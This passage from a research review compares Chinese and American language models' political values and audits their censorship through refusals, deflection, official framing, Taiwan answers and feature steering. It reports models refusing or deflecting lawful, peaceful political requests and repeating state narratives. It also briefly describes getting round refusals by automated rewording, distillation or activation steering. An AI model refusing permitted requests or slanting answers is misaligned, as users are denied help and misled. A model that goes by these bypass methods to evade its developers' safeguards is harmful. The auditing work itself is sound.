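The scores are also open to question. Models from the four families under test decided which dimensions each statement concerned and what agreeing with it meant. Four people checked a sample of 56 statements and accepted about 95 per cent of the decisions about relevance. But agreeing that "Unpaid internships should be banned" counted as rejecting unequal power, even though someone could oppose a ban simply because they expect it to leave students with fewer openings. The Chinese versions came from Google Translate, and no Chinese speaker checked them.

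### Swiss questions and Swiss referendums

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models with politicians instead of national averages. It used questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that helps voters find candidates who share their views. Barmettler put the questions to 66 models from five countries, including China and the United States, and compared their answers to 67 of the questions with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All the models fell in a narrow area to the left of the parliament's centre. Their country of origin made no detectable difference, as chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed about 87 per cent of the time. Leading models from 19 families agreed with one another more than members of the same Swiss party did.

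Barmettler treats this as a test of the claim that models reflect their creators' ideology. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the clearest differences in the earlier study concerned Chinese politics, and Chinese regulators have no evident interest in how models answer questions about the Swiss minimum wage. Barmettler also asked the Smartvote questions only in German, so the test would miss any differences that appear only when models answer in Chinese.

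Barmettler then gave nine leading models a short official summary of each of 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026, and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini refused almost every time in German, which left eight models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus. On the questionnaire, the models had agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats four percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which parties it would side with in the votes.

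Barmettler favours the explanation that questionnaires mostly ask about principles, while a bill comes with costs and details. Left-wing parties often support change, so a model that becomes more reluctant to approve proposals will agree with them less, even if it has not moved to the right. Grok's results fit this account well. It voted no on 94 per cent of the referendums and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate. The change from four possible answers to two may also have contributed. Barmettler argues that this could not reverse the pattern, but accepts that the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

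The referendum results cover only two Chinese models, so they provide little evidence about the effect of nationality. Those two also did not stand out in how much their answers changed with the language. DeepSeek gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 81 per cent of votes and Qwen on 83 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 50 per cent for a model from the French company Mistral.

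### Which country's rules a chatbot assumes

A user who asks about unemployment insurance often doesn't say which country they live in. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested which country four American and three Chinese models assume in such cases. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", on taxes, labour rights, healthcare and similar subjects, and removed every clue to the country. Each model answered every prompt in English and Chinese under three sets of instructions, which gave 2,520 answers. A bilingual reader labelled each answer by the country whose rules it described. A second reader labelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83 per cent.

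The table averages the results over the three sets of instructions. Most of the remaining answers compared several countries or stayed general.

| Models | English prompt, American rules | English prompt, Chinese rules | Chinese prompt, American rules | Chinese prompt, Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 42.9% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 48.8% |
| Chinese | 38.7% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 51.3% |

American and Chinese models behaved almost identically. Switching from English to Chinese prompts raised the share of answers based on Chinese rules by about 48 percentage points in both groups, and all seven models shifted in the same direction. When told to give a single answer, the models were more likely to commit to one country, and 74.5 per cent of their answers to English prompts described American rules.

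A Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about sick pay could therefore get confident advice about Chinese law from either country's models. This is a practical error, not direct evidence of a model's values. It could still look like a difference in values, because an answer about free expression that describes Chinese law reads very differently from one that describes the American constitution. The prompts were bare phrases rather than realistic requests, so the percentages may differ for ordinary users.

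### Respect for authority, measured several ways

Respect for authority shows how much depends on the method. Each of these approaches would turn it into a different task:

| Method | What the model does | What counts as respect for authority |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Rates a statement that children should above all learn obedience | A high rating |
| Description | Describes rulers and dissidents | A warmer tone towards the rulers |
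| Debate statement | Says whether unpaid internships should be banned | Opposing the ban |
| Advice | Advises an employee who has a better idea than the manager | Recommending caution |
| Dilemma | Chooses between a child's wishes and the parents' | Siding with the parents |
| Referendum | Votes on a bill | Voting as the government recommends |
| Audit of assumed rules | Explains how to complain about an official | Nothing, since the method records only which country's procedure the answer describes |

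The questionnaire statement comes from a 30-statement scale of authoritarian attitudes. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues gave the scale to eight models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, in *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2026). Most models disagreed with the statements on average, but they disagreed less in Mandarin than in English. One statement was that young people most need strict discipline and determination. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an American model, rated it 2.67 out of 6 in English and 4.00 in Mandarin, where 1 was the lowest possible rating, so the language of the question determined which side of the midpoint its answer fell on.

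Results can differ again when models give advice. The three American models in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* were 1.85 points more individualist than survey respondents about a woman's career after marriage, but 0.26 points more deferential about challenging a manager. *C-VARC* (2025) tests models on dilemmas between conflicting social rules. In one dilemma, models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao, along with GPT-4o, put a child's preferences first, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 chose parental authority. The models did not divide by country here, but this is only one of nearly 11,000 dilemmas.

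DeepSeek's models look egalitarian on the debate statements and deferential in the referendums, where V3.2 voted as the Swiss government recommended 89 per cent of the time. Barmettler doubts that this was deference, because the model agreed just as often with Die Mitte, a centrist party. Both rates of agreement may reflect moderate views on Swiss policy. The debate study used an older DeepSeek model, so some of the contrast could come from the difference in models rather than the difference in methods.

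*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) avoided that problem by testing the same 17 models in four ways, all in English. The models rated statements from 15 psychological questionnaires, discussed the same statements in their own words, chose how to act in short scenarios, and carried out 1,000 realistic writing tasks about politics. The researchers counted how often the answers were authoritarian, a category that includes submission to authority, support for harsh punishment and attachment to tradition. All the models gave a substantial share of authoritarian answers to the questionnaires and a much smaller share in the writing tasks, where submission was the most common of the three. Questionnaires may overstate how authoritarian the models are, but many writing tasks also give a model little opportunity to express such views.

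A model's country of origin did not predict its results. When the models discussed the statements in their own words, 17 per cent of answers from DeepSeek V3.2 and 40 per cent from a small Qwen3 model were authoritarian, compared with 21 per cent from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 52 per cent from Grok 4.1 Fast, which are both American. These estimates are rough, with intervals of 7 to 36 per cent for DeepSeek and 26 to 80 per cent for Qwen.

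### Why the methods disagree

The choice of topic probably explains most of the disagreement over whether a model's origin matters, because Chinese and American models differ most clearly on Chinese politics, including in what they refuse to discuss.

A model's answer also depends on the task around the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models, one of them Qwen3, choose between pairs of countries on qualities such as "better vibes" or life expectancy. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. In 37 per cent of 300 comparisons between two of these settings, the models' choices differed by more than chance would explain. Rewording the same request had a much smaller effect. A questionnaire with no surrounding task therefore tests a model in only one of the settings in which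 people use it.

Free answers also have to be scored, which adds errors that a rating from 1 to 10 avoids. Buyl and colleagues had each model judge its own text, so if a Chinese model and an American model wrote the same description but judged it differently, the study would record a difference in their attitudes. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* used two other models as judges. Their scores correlated at 0.575, which means one judge's scores accounted for only about a third of the variation in the other's.

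Einwiller and colleagues corrected for such mistakes by comparing their judges with human labels:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 20 per cent of a model's answers as authoritarian. If it catches 80 per cent of the answers that really are authoritarian and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, the true share is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 14 per cent. This correction assumes the judge errs at the same rates for every model. If it misreads Qwen's style more often than Claude's, a false difference between the two models will remain.

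Finally, open-ended studies tend to include few models because each answer takes more work to produce and score. The debate study needed about 100,000 requests for four models. It would probably have concluded that Chinese models resemble American ones if DeepSeek had been its only Chinese model, and it would have found an even larger national difference with Qwen alone.

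## Audits of political refusal and state narratives

When people ask about dissidents, protests, Xinjiang or Taiwan, Chinese models refuse, change the subject or repeat the Chinese government's position more often than American models do. Audits using different methods have found this, though they disagree about how large the difference is and how it varies with the language of the question. Some newer Chinese models refuse less often but repeat that position more often, so counting refusals is becoming a poor way to measure restrictions. American models behave the same way to a lesser degree, mainly when people write to them in Chinese.

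### The forms a restriction takes

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | A chatbot asked about Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in detention, suggests changing the subject |
| Deflection | A model asked to help organise a petition recommends official channels instead |
| Official line | A model describes a detention camp in Xinjiang as a vocational training centre |
| Omission | A model explains how China manages the internet without mentioning that it blocks foreign sites |

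The Liu Xiaobo example comes from Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which found that none of three leading Chinese chatbots gave any information about him. A user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but the other forms and outright invention look like ordinary answers. In another audit, a Chinese model described Liu as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

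### Refusal rates in nine models

In that audit, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in up to 100 separate conversations per model. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events censored on Chinese social media.

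| Model | Refused in Chinese | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | About 8% |
| Five American models | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist the authorities arrested. A model that lacked these facts would also fail the test, but missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation because DeepSeek, the most capable of the four Chinese models, had the worst result.

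Pan and Xu also checked whether training text or general weakness could explain the refusals. The Chinese models refused somewhat less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions about China, the two groups behaved much more alike. ChatGLM, which refused least, was based on a version released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with regulation causing refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain why it refused least.

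The study provides little evidence about frontier models, because its only Chinese model from 2025 is DeepSeek. Pan and Xu also wrote the questions in June 2023. Their software counted an answer as a refusal only if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", so it would have missed a long, polite evasion.

### CAISI's narrative scores

CAISI measures how much a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's positions. It lists the party's talking points for each question, and the model's score is the average percentage of them that its answers agree with. If one answer agrees with two of four talking points, another with none of five, and a third with one of four, the score is the average of 50, 0 and 25, or 25 per cent.

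CAISI scored Kimi K2 Thinking's agreement with Chinese state narratives at about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and found very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese, the model scored about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Anyone who tested K2 Thinking only in English would have concluded that it had few restrictions.

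These scores can't be compared with those in CAISI's September 2025 report, which found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of the party's "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as American models did. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the earlier test used 190 open-ended questions. CAISI added questions and talking points before it tested Kimi, and a longer list of talking points can change a score even if the model's answers stay the same. An answer that matches two talking points scores 50 per cent if the list has four and 25 per cent if it has eight. K2 Thinking and R1-0528 can be compared with each other because CAISI scored both on the expanded version.

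### The same request in China and abroad

For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu and colleagues wrote 72 requests in which an ordinary citizen asks for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and invented towns. The versions differed only in the place names and the name of the government.

The table shows how often models refused in English. The Chinese group consisted of Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, and the American group of GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

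| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Moving a request to China raised the Chinese models' refusals by 62 percentage points, far more than general caution about politics could explain.

Half the requests asked for help organising other people, for instance for a petition or a strike. The other half asked for help with research and writing that the user would do alone. Liu and colleagues also varied whether the user supported or opposed the government's policy. These are the Chinese models' refusal rates across all three settings:

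| | Writing alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposing the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help someone write against it. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors left much criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. Organising alone was not enough to cause most of these refusals, as it raised the refusal rate by only 8 points for non-political events such as a charity book drive.

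The models did not follow that pattern exactly, since they still refused 42 per cent of requests for critical writing that involved nobody else. Misunderstanding does not explain these refusals, because when Liu and colleagues asked the models in Chinese to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four correctly labelled 95 per cent of such writing as unlikely to mobilise anyone. Doubao refused some of the classification questions. One explanation that Liu and colleagues consider is that developers restrict too much because they fear penalties for restricting too little.

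### Answers that evade without refusing

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the difference in refusals between requests set in China and abroad fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. Much of the resistance had shifted to deflection, which is less visible than refusal. The Chinese models deflected 23 per cent of the political requests in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English. If a model refuses 40 of 100 requests and deflects another 23, an audit that counts only refusals will record 40, although 63 users did not get the help they asked for.

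Counting deflections makes the difference in Chinese larger, but it is still smaller than the difference in English. AI reviewers classified the answers, and their classification of the Chinese answers was still preliminary.

Answers that give the official version are harder to detect than refusals. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine small open-weight models that accept images. They showed the models 200 pictures related to Chinese politics and, in a separate test, named some of the subjects without a picture. They collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English. An AI judge checked whether each answer was a refusal and, separately, whether it promoted the government's account, for example by describing the tanks of 1989 as a military parade. A search for typical refusal phrases found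 73 per cent of the refusals but less than 5 per cent of the answers with official framing.

Four generations of Alibaba's Qwen show the change most clearly:

| Model | Refusals | Official framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Yang and colleagues interpret this as censorship moving from refusals to fluent answers. But official framing rose by 28 points while refusals fell by only about four, so most of the new framing did not replace refusals. The typical answer also became about four times as long, which gave the newer models more room for official phrases. The models also differed in size and design, so a change in Alibaba's political training may not explain the trend.

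Prompting in Chinese raised the share of answers with official framing from 5.9 to 16.0 per cent, and the share rose in every model. The evidence for an effect of country of origin is weaker. The seven Chinese models used official framing in 12.9 per cent of answers, compared with 4.0 per cent for two models from Meta and Mistral. That is a ratio of 3.2, but a second AI judge put it at about 1.6, and with so few models the difference could be due to chance. Both judges missed more than half of the cases that human experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher. The experts often disagreed about what counted as official framing.

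Whether models give the official account seems to depend more on their recognising the subject than on details in the picture. They gave it in 36.5 per cent of answers when the prompt named the subject, but in 9.8 per cent when they saw a picture of the same subjects. A bare silhouette from a photograph of the 1989 hunger strike still produced it in nine of 54 attempts, while silhouettes of a cat and a child never did.

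### Taiwan

Taiwan has its own elected government, but Beijing claims it as part of China. Ko's bilingual test had ten questions, including "Is Taiwan a country?", and the Chinese versions were in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, avoid standard party phrases and not dodge the question. The table shows the number of questions passed by each of nine models, out of the 17 tested.

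| Model | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |

Ko, a politician in Taiwan, did most of the scoring. The pass mark was also based on Taiwan's own view of its status, so an answer that neutrally described both positions could fail. This makes the middle scores hard to interpret. The zeros are clearer, because R1's written reasoning and Qwen3 Max's answers stated outright that Taiwan is part of China.

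Ko suspects that DeepSeek tuned its chat model to promote Beijing's view abroad, because the model did worse in English. The evidence for this is thin. Four questions passed only in Chinese and none passed only in English. If language made no difference, each of the four would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance that all four would go the same way is

2 × (1/2)<sup>4</sup> = 1/8

Ko's own calculation gives about one in 22, but it uses an approximation that is unreliable for so few questions.

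*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern in R1. It compared the model with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news. R1's answers contained the most propaganda in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, less in Traditional Chinese and almost none in English. Ko's choice of Traditional Chinese may therefore have produced milder answers than mainland users would get. Most of the researchers work at Taiwan AI Labs, and their scoring relied mainly on GPT-4o, which was only about 80 per cent accurate in a trial.

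### Weights or filters

Every downloaded copy of a model includes the restrictions in its weights but not the filters on the developer's service. Some of the results above clearly came from filters. For several of Ko's questions, Alibaba's server returned an error instead of an answer from Qwen3 Max. Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes told Pan and Xu to choose another topic and then deleted the conversation.

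Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared R1 on DeepSeek's own service with a copy hosted by Amazon. They put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to these two versions and six other models and chatbots. Software turned every answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers getting similar lists. For each model they calculated

deviation = average of (1 − cosine similarity)

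over the other seven models and all the questions. An AI judge separately scored the answers for evasion and slant.

By both measures, R1 stood out from the other models on DeepSeek's service but not on Amazon's. DeepSeek may have added a filter or instructions, or its service may have run a different version of the model. A test of DeepSeek's own service can therefore misrepresent what Amazon's customers see.

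However, Yang and colleagues note that Naseh and colleagues traced R1's censorship to its weights. The two results are compatible because Amazon's copy could censor a narrow set of questions without differing much from other models on average. Naseh and colleagues chose prompts that R1 censored, while Arbabi and Kerschbaum averaged over 100 questions that GPT-4o had written. Yang and colleagues also found official framing in models with published weights, as did researchers who examined Qwen's internal workings.

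Reports disagree about how easily other developers can remove restrictions from the weights. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but a model distilled from it acknowledged the camps. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by a Swedish government agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official guidance. Users may not need to change the weights to get around refusals. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to reword political requests that Chinese models had refused in English, and the models then complied with 74.5 per cent of them.

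### A feature for the party's position

The lists of numbers that pass through a model's layers are called activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained software to break these lists into simpler parts, called features, that often correspond to recognisable ideas. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and reserved some features for each model alone:

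Qwen's activations ≈ shared features + Qwen-only features

Llama's activations ≈ shared features + Llama-only features

Each feature is a direction, meaning a fixed list of numbers. To test what one does, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote:

new activations = old activations + k × direction

A positive k strengthens the feature, and a negative k weakens it.

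One of the Qwen-only features was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote propaganda when Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened this feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. They found similar effects across 30 prompts, while the same change to Llama did almost nothing. This is direct evidence that something in Qwen's weights affects its political answers, because no outside service was involved.

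The researchers also found a counterpart in Llama, a feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned Llama's normally balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, but weakening it had no clear effect. The experiment therefore shows that Llama can express American exceptionalism, but it does not show that the feature usually slants its answers. Qwen's feature, by contrast, did affect the model's normal behavior. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the researchers found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

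The Chinese feature appeared in every training run of the software, and the American one in four of five. More specific Qwen features, including one for Beijing's claim to Taiwan, appeared less reliably. A DeepSeek model also had a party feature, but this is weak confirmation because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B. All the models were small, and the method cannot show whether a feature came from pretraining text or deliberate post-training.

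### American models under the same tests

Arbabi and Kerschbaum also asked 100 questions on politically sensitive American topics. No model stood out, and the two versions of R1 were nearly indistinguishable. The method detects only a model that differs from the others, so it would miss an American slant shared by all eight. The result therefore doesn't show that the models were neutral about the United States.

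On a set of 50 questions about Meta, the company's own chatbot deviated from the others tested, but a copy of Llama 4, the model behind it, did not. Meta therefore seems to restrict what its service will discuss about the company, much as DeepSeek's service restricts discussion of China.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, American models refused 22.9 per cent of requests set in China but none of those set in democracies outside China, including some involving American cities such as Chicago and Boston. Their refusals therefore did not protect the American government. The refusals may have been meant to protect users from the risks of organising in China, but the study did not test this. American models also refused requests for help with organising about 15 percentage points more often than requests for help with writing, compared with a gap of 27 points for Chinese models.

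The language of a question also affects how American models answer. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, found that commercial models answer more positively about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that these models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it tested, including Western ones. The *Nature* study attributes at least part of the effect to training text from Chinese state media, so Beijing can influence American models without regulating the companies that make them.

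Most audits test more thoroughly for Chinese state narratives than for American ones. CAISI's score counts only the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, so it doesn't measure whether GPT-5 repeats the US government's. Huang and colleagues looked for anti-American sentiment but not for pro-American propaganda. There is therefore much stronger evidence that Chinese models favour their government than that American models do not favour theirs.

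### American on morals, Beijing's line on Taiwan

Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models' moral answers lean American, which is consistent with these audits. Neither of the study's two questionnaires included a question about Taiwan, so a model could repeat Beijing's position every time it was asked about the island and still get the same scores.

The models' answers on moral questions and on Taiwan probably have different causes. Shared text and training methods could explain the moral answers, while Chinese law gives developers a reason to train models specifically on Taiwan. The experiment by Naseh and colleagues suggests that a few targeted examples would be enough for that training.

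These restrictions sometimes extend beyond politics. Huang and colleagues found propaganda in some of R1's answers about culture and daily life. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.
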